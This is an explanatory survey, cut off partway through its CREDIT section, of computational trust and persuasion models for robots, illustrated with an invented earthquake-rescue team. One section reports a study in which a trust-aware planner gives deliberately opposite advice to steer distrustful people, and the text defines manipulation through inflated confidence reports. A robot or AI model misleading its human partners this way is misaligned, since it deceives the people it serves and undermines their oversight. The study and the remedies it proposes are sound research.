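# Trust and Persuasion Models for Robots in Human-Robot Teams

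## Human-robot teams and the terms trust, persuasion and norm

A human-robot team is a group of at least one person and at least one robot that share a goal and depend on one another's work to reach it. In search and rescue, a common example, a robot can enter a building that might collapse on a firefighter, but someone must decide where it goes and how to interpret its reports. Webb and Hunt (2025), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, expect greater autonomy to make such teams more effective, but also to strain trust whenever a robot makes a mistake or seems to put other priorities above the team's. Both humans and robots have to judge which teammates to rely on and for what, and sometimes have to change a teammate's mind.

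An invented mission helps to fix the terms. An earthquake has damaged an office building. A human commander stands outside with a tablet and directs two wheeled ground robots, G1 and G2, and a drone, D. The ground robots search rooms for survivors and gas leaks. D flies along the corridors and past the windows, and its camera catches part of what the ground robots do. The team works under two norms:

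- A robot enters an occupied room only with the commander's approval.
- A robot reports a room cleared only after a full scan.

The approval norm protects survivors from debris that a machine might dislodge onto them. The scan norm guards against false reports that a room is clear, which could leave survivors behind because nobody goes back to check.

Real experiments have come close to this. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people in Bristol to search a floor of a former department store for imaginary gas leaks, each with two rover robots. Participants needed a robot's help at five of the ten inspection points. For half of them, the robots stopped responding for three minutes during the search. Two experimenters drove the rovers by remote control, but the participants, like the commander, still had to decide how far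 to rely on machines they had never met. "Swift trust" is the provisional confidence that strangers need to start work at once.

### Two definitions of trust

The most cited definition of trust comes from the study of organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", the trustee. The trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee. The definition therefore allows the trustor some control, so a commander who can watch G1 through D's camera can still trust G1. But Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls may keep trust from growing, because people then attribute a trustee's good conduct to the controls.

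*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely too much on automatic systems or refuse to use them. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose.

The definitions place trust at different points between thought and action. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and willingness to be vulnerable as an intention. They separate the two because many things besides trust affect what people intend and do. A commander who trusts G1's autopilot may still steer G1 by hand because they are confident in their own driving, or because engaging the autopilot would take more time than it saves.

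Researchers also disagree about who or what can be a trustee. Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to parties that the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants crops in the hope of rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather. Lee and See count automation among the agents that people trust. Whether a commander perceives volition in a wheeled robot is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between commanders.

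Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, try to combine the definitions. In their model, the trustor forms an intention to trust by weighing an attitude, perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk. The model is useful, but it slightly reorders the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues, in which willingness comes first and the trustor then compares it with the risk of the situation before acting. Mayer and colleagues also call this willingness an "attitude" at one point, so the contrast between attitude and willingness is less sharp than it appears in later citations.

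A robot has no attitudes in the psychologist's sense, and designers of robot software usually need something they can compute. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, treat trust as a belief about trustworthiness:

T(x, y) = Bₓ(TW_y(x))

The trust of agent x in agent y is x's belief (B) about y's trustworthiness (TW) towards x. Trustworthiness is relative to x because y may be better disposed towards some teammates than others. On this reading, G1's trust in G2 is an estimate in G1's memory that G1's planning software uses. The estimate is closer to trust as an attitude, as Lee and See define it, than to trust as a willingness, because it leaves out how much is at stake.

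### Trustworthiness, reliance and advice-taking

Trustworthiness is how well the trustee will actually do what the trustor relies on it to do. If falling plaster cracks G2's scanner halfway through the mission and nobody notices, G2's trustworthiness as a searcher drops, but the commander's trust in G2 doesn't change.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds trustworthiness, as the commander's trust in G2 now does, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") falls short of it. Both have had serious consequences outside the laboratory. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Trust can also be too coarse.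 A commander's trust has low resolution if it barely changes when a robot's ability changes a great deal, and low specificity if the commander trusts "the robot" without distinguishing its scanner from its steering.

Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always reflect trust. The commander trusts G1 more than G2, but G1 is at the far end of the building with a low battery, so the commander assigns the next room to G2. An observer who inferred trust from the assignments alone would wrongly conclude that the commander trusts G2 more. Mayer and colleagues similarly note that an employee may cooperate with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

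Advice-taking means doing what a robot recommends or asks, which a person can do without trusting the robot's judgement. When D recommends the east stairwell over the west one, the commander doubts D's judgement of stairwells but agrees because the detour has no downside. Conversely, Wisniewski and colleagues describe drivers who say they trust their navigation system but stay on their usual route. Advice-taking also differs from norm compliance, which is acting as the norms in force require. If D asks G1 to enter a room where a survivor is lying, and G1 goes in without the commander's approval, G1 has taken D's advice but broken a norm.

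### Performance trust and moral trust

A commander who trusts G2 might expect its scanner to work, or might expect G2 not to file a false report. G2 could meet one expectation without meeting the other, and people seem to distinguish the two when they think about trust in general. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes the studies behind a trust questionnaire. In the most telling study, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into two to six groups of their own choosing. Although fewer groups would have meant less work, 74% made four or more. Their groupings formed five clusters along two axes, performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust covers reliability and competence, while moral trust covers ethics, transparency and benevolence.

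The evidence is stronger for the two axes than for all five clusters. When people rate a particular agent instead of sorting words, the five scores correlate strongly (often above 0.5), and factor analyses typically recover only two dimensions. Malle and Ullman respond that in one study each score responded most to information about the quality it measures. Information about kindness, for instance, changed the benevolence score more than the other four.

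Many people also doubt that moral words apply to a robot. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), participants rated the small humanoid robot Nao after games in which it divided its support fairly or unfairly. They marked moral-trust items as not applicable about eight times as often as performance items. Those who answered gave Nao a mean moral-trust score of 4.21 when it had supported both players equally and 2.55 when it had been unfair early in the game. Performance trust also fell, so people may see an unfair robot as less competent.

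Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, divide trust differently, into capability, predictability and integrity. This division suits software better because a robot can look for evidence of each part in what its teammates do. Capability is whether the teammate is the right one for the task. Predictability is whether its actions fit the team's goals and principles and its own situation, and integrity is whether they support the team and those principles. Milivojevic and colleagues take integrity to cover roughly what Malle and Ullman call moral trust.

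In this scheme, integrity is a property of an action, and an observer judges each action separately. If G2 reports a room cleared after half a scan, that report has low integrity, regardless of what G2 did an hour ago. Hunt and colleagues prefer this because the observing robot then needs no theory of its teammate's mind. A drawback is that integrity partly overlaps with predictability, since a half-finished scan also fails to fit the team's principles and so counts against predictability. Predictability in the everyday sense is not grounds for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who is perfectly predictable because he always "shoots the messenger", so nobody brings him bad news.

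The components of trust are hard to measure. In the Bristol experiment, Milivojevic and colleagues proposed measuring integrity by points earned on shared tasks and capability by points earned alone, and treating a high number of messages to the robots as a sign of low predictability. They concede that points earned alone could equally indicate selfishness.

### Natural and artificial trust

Any member of a team can trust any other, and a robot may need to represent several of these relationships. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of trust. Artificial trust is the robot's own trust in a person or another robot, such as G1's estimate of how well G2 scans. Natural trust is the robot's estimate of how much another agent trusts it, such as G1's estimate of how much the commander trusts G1. Among 1,916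 papers published between 2013 and 2023, they found 101 with an experimentally tested mathematical model of either kind.

In the notation of Centeio Jorge and colleagues, natural trust is a belief about a belief, B_r(B_c(TW_r(c))), where r is the robot and c is the commander. The commander may misjudge the robot, and the robot may separately misjudge the commander's opinion of it. The two kinds of trust also interact. If G1 warns the commander to keep away from a leaning wall, how far G1 should count on the commander to comply depends partly on whether the commander trusts G1.

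When an agent has no experience of a teammate, it can rely on what others report. A reputation is an estimate of trustworthiness built from such reports. For example, if G1 has never seen G2 at work, it can base G2's reputation on D's account of G2's last six scans.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion is the use of communication, without force, to change what an agent believes or intends. Suppose D's thermal camera picks up a faint heat source in a closed room, and the commander is reluctant to approve entry. D persuades the commander if it sends the image and reports the detector's 60% confidence, and the commander then approves.

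Coercion changes an agent's options without addressing its reasons. D would coerce the commander if it withheld its video feed until the commander gave approval. The difference between persuasion and force is even clearer between machines. A message that gives G1's planner a new fact to weigh is persuasion, while a command that overwrites the planner's decision is force. Coercion can also backfire. Mayer and colleagues quote the sociologist Diego Gambetta's remark that it may enforce cooperation in specific acts while making betrayal more likely in others.

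Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion, because it also works by communication. D manipulates if it reports 95% confidence when its detector gave 60%. It arguably also manipulates if every statement is true but it picks the most harrowing image because a tired commander will respond to it. A rough test is whether the message would still work if the commander knew how and why D had chosen it. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Emotional appeals are the usual hard case, because a statement like "Someone may be dying in there" can be both the most moving thing to say and the most relevant.

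### Norms, goals and physical limits

A norm is a shared rule that requires, forbids or permits an action in given circumstances. It differs from a goal, which is an outcome to bring about, and from a physical limit, which is something the robot cannot do. For example, G1's goal is to search the ground floor, and its inability to climb stairs is a physical limit. The rule that it may not enter an occupied room without approval is a norm, because G1 is physically able to enter.

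A norm differs from a goal or a physical limit because a robot can break it, and doing so is a fault even if it serves the goal. G1 would finish sooner if it skipped the wait for approval, but the norm forbids this. By contrast, a robot that runs out of battery has missed its goal, perhaps through no fault of anyone's, and no robot can violate a physical limit. Hunt and colleagues express part of this distinction as "Principles command; values recommend; goals direct", where principles are the general propositions from which norms arise. In their example, the goal is to defuse a bomb, and the legal principle is to do it without loss of life. They think people can encode goals and legal principles for robots but doubt that anyone can do the same for social values, which shift with context.

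Even a codified norm depends on perception. The approval norm applies only to occupied rooms, so a robot that mistakes a survivor for a pile of coats will break the norm without detecting the violation.

### Bayes' rule and the Beta distribution

Many trust models come down to keeping an estimate and revising it as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the revision. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

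P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence is its earlier probability, scaled up or down by how well the hypothesis predicted that evidence. Suppose the commander thinks G2's scanner is 90% likely to be sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. A sound scanner misses 5% of test markers and a cracked one misses 50%. If G2 misses a marker, the odds that its scanner is sound fall to 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%, because a cracked scanner is ten times as likely to miss. A second miss lowers the probability to about 8%.

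Often an agent needs to estimate how frequently a robot succeeds, p, rather than whether the robot is sound or broken. The Beta distribution describes the agent's uncertainty about p with two numbers, α and β, which work as running counts of successes and failures. A common starting point is α = 1 and β = 1, which treats every value of p as equally likely. Each success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. If p stays fixed and the trials are independent, this is exactly the update Bayes' rule prescribes, because the Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), and a success multiplies it by p while a failure multiplies it by 1−p.

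The mean, α / (α + β), serves as a trust score. After eight good scans and two bad ones, G2's counts are 9 and 3 and its score is 0.75. After eighty good and twenty bad, the score is 0.79, but the standard deviation has fallen from about 0.12 to 0.04, so the trustor has much better grounds for relying on the score. The starting counts can represent what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust, the trustor's general readiness to trust before knowing anything about the trustee. If an agent starts every newcomer at 8 and 2, the newcomer's initial score is 0.8, and it takes several failures to lower it much.

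This counting method has weaknesses. It assumes that p does not change, which is false once plaster has hit the scanner. A usual remedy is to shrink the old counts a little at each step so that recent trials weigh more. The method also treats a failed scan and a false report as equal failures unless the designer counts them separately. Somebody has to decide which trials were successes, which may be the hardest part in a smoke-filled building. Finally, a score of 0.75 may be more than enough to rely on G2 in an empty storeroom but far too low in a room where a missed survivor would be left behind.

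## How a robot estimates people's trust in it

If G1 could estimate how much the commander trusts it, it could explain itself more when trust is too low and point out its scanner's weak spots when trust is too high. But nobody can observe trust directly, and the commander has no time for questionnaires during a search. G1 has to infer trust from what it can log, mainly its own successes and faults and the commander's reactions to them. About half of the 101 papers in the review by Vinanzi and colleagues model natural trust, meaning a person's trust in a robot.

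Most of the 101 papers, which cover both natural and artificial trust, use simple mathematics. Fifty-four use deterministic models, in which the same inputs always produce the same trust value, and 28 use probabilistic ones. Eight use machine learning, two use game theory, and nine combine methods. The most common method is a weighted sum of factors such as success rate and speed.

### Time-series models

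A time-series model computes trust at each step from trust at the previous step and from what the robot has just done. In a stripped-down version,

T_k = a × T_{k−1} + b × P_k − c × F_k

where T_k is trust at step k, P_k is the robot's performance from 0 to 1, and F_k is 1 if the robot had a fault and 0 otherwise. An early and influential example, Lee and Moray's ARMAV model (auto-regressive moving average vector), also includes performance and faults from the step before.

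Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and c is 0.15, and the commander's trust in G1 is 0.74. G1 then gets stuck on rubble and logs a fault, and its performance falls to 0.4. Trust drops to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.15, or 0.52. Three steps of performance at 0.9 bring it back only to 0.71. The closer a is to 1, the longer old events affect trust.

F is the weak point because people do not treat all faults alike. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) asked 30 people to supervise a robot that steered along a road. Trust fell when the robot lost the road for no visible reason, and when it started badly and then improved. In another scenario, the task changed at a junction and the robot failed to follow the change, but participants knew it was unable to. Average trust then rose slightly, whereas a model that subtracts a penalty for every fault would have predicted a loss. Xu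 also found that participants' own characteristics, such as expertise and attitudes, explained changes in trust better than events in the session did. A regression model without those personal measures had a typical error of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, which Xu considers only moderate predictive power.

### OPTIMo, a dynamic Bayesian network

Xu and Gregory Dudek designed OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), first published in 2015, to fit each supervisor separately and to learn from the supervisor's behaviour as well as the robot's. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities to one another and to their own values a moment earlier. Some of the variables can be observed, but the supervisor's trust, a number between 0 and 1, is hidden. OPTIMo keeps a probability for each of 300 possible trust values and updates these probabilities every few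 seconds.

Each revision has two stages. First, OPTIMo shifts every candidate value according to the robot's performance p:

expected trust now = trust before + ω_b + ω_p × p_k + ω_d × (p_k − p_{k−1})

Each supervisor has their own values for the three weights ω, and a small random spread allows for unexplained changes in trust. OPTIMo then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate based on what the supervisor has just done. If the supervisor takes over the steering, low or falling trust becomes more probable, unless they took over for another reason, such as a change of target. OPTIMo also uses the supervisor's presses on buttons for "trust gained", "trust lost" and "trust unchanged", and occasional ratings on a slider. Any of these reports can be missing at a given step.

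In Xu's fitted model of one participant, three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064, the first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds of failure lowered it by 0.0089. The fitted probability of a takeover fell steeply as trust rose. It was 99.6% with trust steady at 0.80, and the same formula gives about 9% at 0.85. For this supervisor, a single takeover is therefore strong evidence that trust has fallen below about 0.84.

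To test OPTIMo, Xu had 21 robotics researchers supervise a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths. OPTIMo learned each person's weights from five sessions and then predicted the trust ratings they gave after five more. On the scale from 0 to 1, its root-mean-square error was 0.16 with updates every three seconds and 0.12 with one update per session. A personal ARMAV model that used only what the robot could log live had an error of 0.32. An ARMAV model pooled across all participants had an error of 0.14, but it also used an outside measure of performance that a robot in the field would rarely have.

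These results are good for a quantity that can't be observed directly, but they are limited. Predicted and reported trust correlated significantly for only a third of the participants, although significance was hard to reach with five test ratings each. The participants had programmed robots for four years on average, and the interface prompted them to press a trust button every five to ten seconds. A commander at a collapsed building would supply far less evidence, mostly takeovers, and Xu's figures do not measure OPTIMo's accuracy on takeovers alone.

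### Beta models with heavier failures

The Beta distribution can also represent a person's trust in a robot if failures count for more than successes. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe each person with four numbers: starting counts α₀ and β₀, and weights v_s for a success and v_f for a failure. Then

α = α₀ + v_s × successes, β = β₀ + v_f × failures

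and expected trust is α / (α + β), as before.

Suppose the commander's trust in G1 starts at 6 successes and 4 failures, or 0.60, and each new success adds v_s = 1 to the first count while each new failure adds v_f = 3 to the second. One failed scan raises the failure count to 7, and trust falls to 6/13, or 0.46. Four good scans bring it back to 10/17, or 0.59, and a fifth brings it to 11/18, or 0.61. Returning to a trust level T after one failure takes (v_f / v_s) × T / (1 − T) successes. That is 4.5 at 0.60, which rounds up to five scans, and 27 at 0.90, so in this model a highly trusted robot needs many more successes to recover from a failure.

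In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) favour this model because it reproduces three known features of trust. Trust depends on its own earlier level, failures change it more than successes do, and it becomes more stable with experience. If the counts had been 60 and 40, the same failed scan would have lowered trust by less than 0.02. That fits earlier experiments in which a drop in reliability lowered trust more when it came early.

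*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of human-robot studies in which failures affected trust about 1.5 times as much as successes. Xu's participant lost about 1.4 times as much trust in three seconds of continued failure as they gained in three seconds of success. The 3 to 1 ratio above is higher than both, but the weights vary from person to person.

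Unequal weights also change what the trust score measures. With equal weights, the score converges on the robot's true success rate. With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time converges on 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The weighted model therefore describes a person who will always undertrust a good robot somewhat, and G1 should not use it to judge how well G2 scans.

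### Reading trust from choices

All these models need some evidence from the person, at least to set the weights. Whether the person takes the robot's advice is the obvious evidence, but it can be badly misleading. For *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018) recruited 73 students at a US military college for eight simulated missions. In each mission, a robot scanned 15 buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous, and the student decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The robot was wrong about three buildings per mission.

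In the second mission, 11 students followed the robot every time. Eight followed it on 12 of the 15 buildings and ignored it only on the three where it was wrong. Another five never put on the gear, but because the robot had declared 14 of the buildings safe, their actions still matched its advice 14 times. If a robot measured trust as the share of its advice that people followed, it would rate the five who disregarded its reports as more trusting than the eight who rejected only the wrong ones.

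Pynadath and colleagues instead compare people's patterns of choices. They count the positions at which a new person's choices differ from those of each earlier participant, find the closest matches, and predict that the new person would answer questions about trust as those people did. This method does not assume any theory of trust, but it cannot predict how trust would change if the robot acted differently, and a robot needs that prediction to plan.

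### Planning with an estimate of trust

The usual tool for such planning is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the robot, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each outcome. Its solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every state to maximise the expected total reward over the task. In a partially observable process, part of the state is hidden. The robot therefore keeps a probability distribution, called its belief, over the hidden part and updates it after each observation.

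*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) treats trust as a hidden variable. A robot arm clears a table with a human partner, who can step in and move an object by hand. Each object has its own rewards for when the arm succeeds, the arm fails or the person intervenes. Chen and colleagues used an online experiment to estimate how trust is likely to change after the robot succeeds or fails, and how likely a person with a given level of trust is to intervene when the robot reaches for a given object.

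The resulting planner starts with easy objects, to build trust, and moves to harder ones once the partner is unlikely to interrupt. To see why, suppose G1 has an easy room and a hard room to search. The easy room is worth 3 points. The hard room is worth 10 if G1 searches it alone but 4 if the commander takes over, because that ties up the commander. The probability that the commander would take over in the hard room is 70% now, but would be only 30% after the commander watches G1 succeed elsewhere.

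- Hard room first: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 3 = 8.8 points.
- Easy room first: 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2 points.

A planner that looked only one step ahead would choose the hard room, since 5.8 points beat 3, and would lose 2.4 points overall.

Chen and colleagues found that planning with trust improved the team's results, but that maximising trust for its own sake might not. A partner who trusts the arm completely does not step in when it is about to fail. Their planner therefore maximises the task reward and considers trust only for its effect on that reward. Later planners model trust in more detail. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), trust also depends on the kind of incident the robot met and whether the person took over.

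### When a planner gives the opposite advice

A planner of this kind depends on its assumptions about what distrustful people do. Guo and colleagues compared two such assumptions in a simulated mission, where a person and a robot search a series of sites that may hold threats. At each site, the robot advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. In the disuse model, a person who does not follow the advice relies on their own judgement, while in the reverse psychology model they do the opposite of what the robot advised.

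Suppose gear is the better choice at the next site, and the person follows advice with a probability of 30%. Under the reverse psychology model, the person wears gear with a probability of 30% if the robot recommends it and 70% if the robot recommends going without. In this model, wrong advice is more likely to produce the right action whenever the probability of following is below one half. Wrong advice also lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite of what the robot recommends and so easier to steer. The disuse model removes this incentive. If the person's own judgement favours gear half the time, they wear it with a probability of 65% after honest advice and 35% after the opposite advice.

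The manipulation can arise without anyone programming the robot to deceive. It requires a planner that predicts contrary behaviour, a person whose trust is already low or can be lowered by the planner, and a reward based only on the task. Guo and colleagues expect any gain to be short-lived, because people may eventually stop using such a robot.

Their remedy is to add a bonus to the robot's reward at each site where its action raises the person's trust. The bonus shrinks as the mission goes on, so the planner builds trust early and prioritizes the task later. In the simulations, this helped establish trust without significantly reducing team performance. However, the planner will still choose to give opposite advice if the task reward for doing so exceeds the bonus. To exclude false advice altogether, a designer would have to remove it from the actions available to the planner.

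It is uncertain how often people behave this way towards robots. Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology between people, but their study had no human participants. Pynadath and colleagues identified patterns of behaviour among the students they studied, and none of the four most common involved doing the opposite of what the robot recommended. However, their robot was right about 12 of 15 buildings, so the students may never have distrusted it enough to do that.

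### Learning what the person values

A person may also reject advice they trust if their priorities differ from the robot's. A planner that treats every refusal as distrust will then try to increase trust when it should address the difference in priorities.

Bhat and colleagues tried to separate trust from values in two experiments with 54 participants in total. Each participant played a soldier who searched a town with a drone. Before each site, the system recommended for or against sending in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost five health points. The planner assumed that people follow the recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise choose for themselves, usually picking the option that better fits how they weigh health against time. It updated its estimate of that weighting after each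 choice using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

The first version of the system assumed that the participant shared its priorities. The second learned the participant's priorities but used them only to predict trust and behaviour, while the third also adopted them as its own. In the first experiment, the system began learning from priorities typical of earlier data, and adopting the participant's priorities brought no apparent benefit. In the second, it began without that information, and adopting them led to higher trust, more agreement and higher ratings of the system's performance, but the team's objective performance stayed the same.

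The system that people trusted more did no better on health or time, but it shared the priorities these participants had set for themselves. Centeio Jorge and colleagues define trustworthiness relative to the person who is trusting, and by that definition the system deserved the extra trust. This reasoning works less well for a rescue team, where a robot that adopts its commander's preference for speed may shift risk onto survivors who had no say.

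### Explanations

A robot can also change people's trust by giving reasons. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each participant worked with one of six versions of a simulated robot on three missions of eight buildings. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without protective gear had to restart the mission. Half of the versions always judged correctly, while the rest had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when gunmen were inside. The robots gave their verdict alone, with a confidence level ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with a report of what each sensor had detected. Software generated both kinds of explanation from the robot's POMDP.

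| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Missions completed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | None | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |
| Faulty camera | Confidence | 6.15 | 97% | 92% |
| Faulty camera | Observations | 6.07 | 94% | 87% |
| Always correct | None | 6.39 | 77% | 93% |
| Always correct | Confidence | 6.18 | 95% | 88% |
| Always correct | Observations | 6.57 | 92% | 93% |

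With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly raised trust, mission success and correct decisions. With the perfect robot, no difference was significant.

People rated their trust in a robot with a broken camera almost as high as their trust in one that never erred, but their decisions suggest that this was not overtrust. The faulty robot's confidence was lower when its sensors disagreed, so people could learn when to discount its verdict, and a robot that gives such warnings is more useful than one that does not. However, Wang and colleagues found that people who received only confidence levels felt they understood how the robot made decisions. This is a concern because a percentage does not explain how the robot decides and would not help anyone trace the fault to the camera.

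The three faulty robots made the same errors, but their trust ratings differed by almost two points out of seven. A model that estimates trust only from a robot's successes and failures would assign all three much the same trust, so it needs a separate term for what the robot communicates.

### Repairing trust after a failure

Trust repair is whatever a robot does to regain trust after a failure. The simplest method is to perform well for long enough, as in the Beta example. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises might work faster. According to Kalluri's research summary, results are mixed, and Esterwood and Robert found in 2023 that none of the four fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. Apologies worked better with people who thought the robot could feel emotion, and explanations worked better with people who thought it had intentions. Timing may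 also matter. Kalluri cites a 2024 study by Tower and Brooks in which robots that acknowledged a failure unprompted kept 41% more trust than robots that only explained it afterwards.

Half of the robots in the experiment by Pynadath and colleagues admitted each wrong assessment and promised to update their algorithms after the mission, an approach taken from research on trust in organisations. Such a promise is risky because it may restore trust even if the fault is never fixed. In Kalluri's simulation, for example, the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust, although the team succeeded at only a third of its tasks. This result reflects the rules Kalluri wrote into the simulation, which included active trust repair, and is not evidence about real teams.

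When OPTIMo's estimate of trust drops well below its recent peak, Xu's robots slow down and smooth their steering until trust recovers. Slower driving limits the damage from jittery motion. It also looks like hesitation, which prompts the supervisor to take over and correct the underlying fault, an advantage over an apology. The robot then adjusts its behaviour to match the correction. Xu tested the method with 46 people who supervised simulated drones and 12 who rode in a self-driving vehicle, and reports that robots with the full set of abilities made teams more efficient.

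### How well researchers have tested these models

Of the 101 papers that Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed, 55 tested their model only in computer simulation and 30 only with physical robots. Eight ran studies in which people watched videos or worked with simulated robots, and another eight combined settings. Most of the physical experiments took place in laboratories. Search and rescue is a common motivation for this research, but 10 of the 12 papers in which people or other agents trusted drones relied mainly on simulation. Simulated people are a particular problem for research on natural trust, because they respond to failures exactly as the modeller assumed they would.

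The review also finds only ten papers that model a robot's trust in a person together with the person's trust in the robot, and all ten use deterministic formulas. It calls for more models that combine methods, for shared data sets, and for attention to consent. A supervisor may not realise that the robot updates its judgement of them with every takeover, and Vinanzi and colleagues want people to know about such estimates and be able to contest them.

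Comparisons between models are even rarer. Most papers compare a robot that uses the trust model with the same robot without it, on a task the researchers designed. The review found only two papers that tested a new model against other published ones, including the 2015 paper on OPTIMo. Without a common task or measure, an error of 0.16 on Xu's drone flights is little evidence of whether OPTIMo would predict trust better than a model tested on something else.

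## How a robot decides which teammates to trust

G1 has to infer how much the commander trusts it, but its own trust in G2 is a number that designers can define however they like. A good definition gives a number that matches how well G2 does the job. The three main ways to compute it are to count G2's past results, to add other agents' reports to that count, or to reason about why G2 succeeds and fails.

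### Learning from direct experience

G2's eight good scans and two bad ones gave it counts of 9 and 3 and a Beta score of 0.75. The stakes determine whether that score is high enough for G1 to rely on G2. Suppose relying on a good scan gains the team G, and relying on a bad one loses it L. G1 should rely on G2 when its trust exceeds L / (G + L). If L equals G, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a survivor is nineteen times as bad as saving time is good, the threshold is 0.95, and G1 should scan the room again itself.

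Shrinking the old counts makes a large difference when a robot's ability changes. Suppose G2 has made 80 good scans and 20 bad ones when plaster cracks its scanner, and it then fails five of the next ten. On a plain tally, its score falls only from 0.79 to 0.77. If G1 instead multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new result, the score falls from about 0.80 to 0.60. The drawback is that, with a factor of 0.9, the counts never add up to much more than ten. The score is therefore never more certain than it was after ten scans, and a couple of unlucky misses can make a working robot look broken.

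### Reports from other agents

G1 rarely has even ten scans by which to judge G2. D has seen more of G2's work and reports twenty good scans. G1 counts each reported scan as half of one it observed itself, so G2's success count rises from 9 to 19 and its score rises from 0.75 to 19/22, or 0.86.

*Trust Alignment and Adaptation* (Koster, 2012) cites a simulation by Conte and Paolucci in which a society of agents gained far more when its members could pass on reputations than when each relied on direct experience alone.

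But the gain depends on the witness reporting accurately. Suppose ten of those twenty scans were bad. An accurate report would have lowered G2's score to 14/22, or 0.64, but the false one raised it to 0.86. The score is the same whether someone tampered with D or D assumed that a robot leaving a room had finished scanning it. Repeated reports can also inflate the score. If the commander's tablet forwards D's twenty reports and G1 counts them as new evidence, the score rises to 29/32, or 0.91, although nobody has seen another scan.

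The usual defence is discounting, or giving a witness less weight the more often its reports have disagreed with G1's own findings. This slows the distortion but does not stop it. Two hundred false reports at a weight of one tenth do as much harm as twenty at full weight, so G1 also needs a limit on how much any one witness can contribute. Forgetting also helps, because false reports lose influence over time, as all reports do, but a witness that keeps sending them can keep the score wrong.

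Discounting also wastes information when the witness is honest but has different standards. D may call a scan good if G2 finished it, while G1 calls it good only if G2 also finished in time. Koster argues that trust is subjective for software as it is for people, so an agent should translate a report before using it. The two agents compare their ratings of interactions they both know about, and the receiver learns a rule that converts the sender's ratings into its own. If G1 learns that only 60% of D's good scans meet its own standard, D's twenty good reports become twelve good and eight bad. At half weight they lower G2's score to 15/22, or 0.68. In Koster's experiments this approach outperformed other methods of translation and coped well with deception. A witness that lies consistently can be as informative as an honest one, because the receiver can learn to translate its reports, but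 no such rule can be learned for a witness that lies unpredictably.

### CREDIT and expected deviations

Counting also treats every result as either a success or a failure, so a scan that finishes one minute late may count the same as one that never finishes. CREDIT (Confidence and REputation Defining Interaction-based Trust) instead measures how far short a partner falls. *Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion* (Ramchurn, 2005) develops this model for software agents that negotiate contracts and may then break them, along with a method of persuasive negotiation.

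In CREDIT, an agreement consists of separate issues, such as price and delivery time. For each issue, the agent subtracts the value of what its partner promised from the value of what its partner delivered. The values lie between 0 and 1, so each difference lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose G2 has agreed to finish 25 scans by a set time. On average, the results were worth 0.10 less to G1 than promised, with a standard deviation of 0.10. CREDIT uses four steps to compute how much G1 trusts G2.

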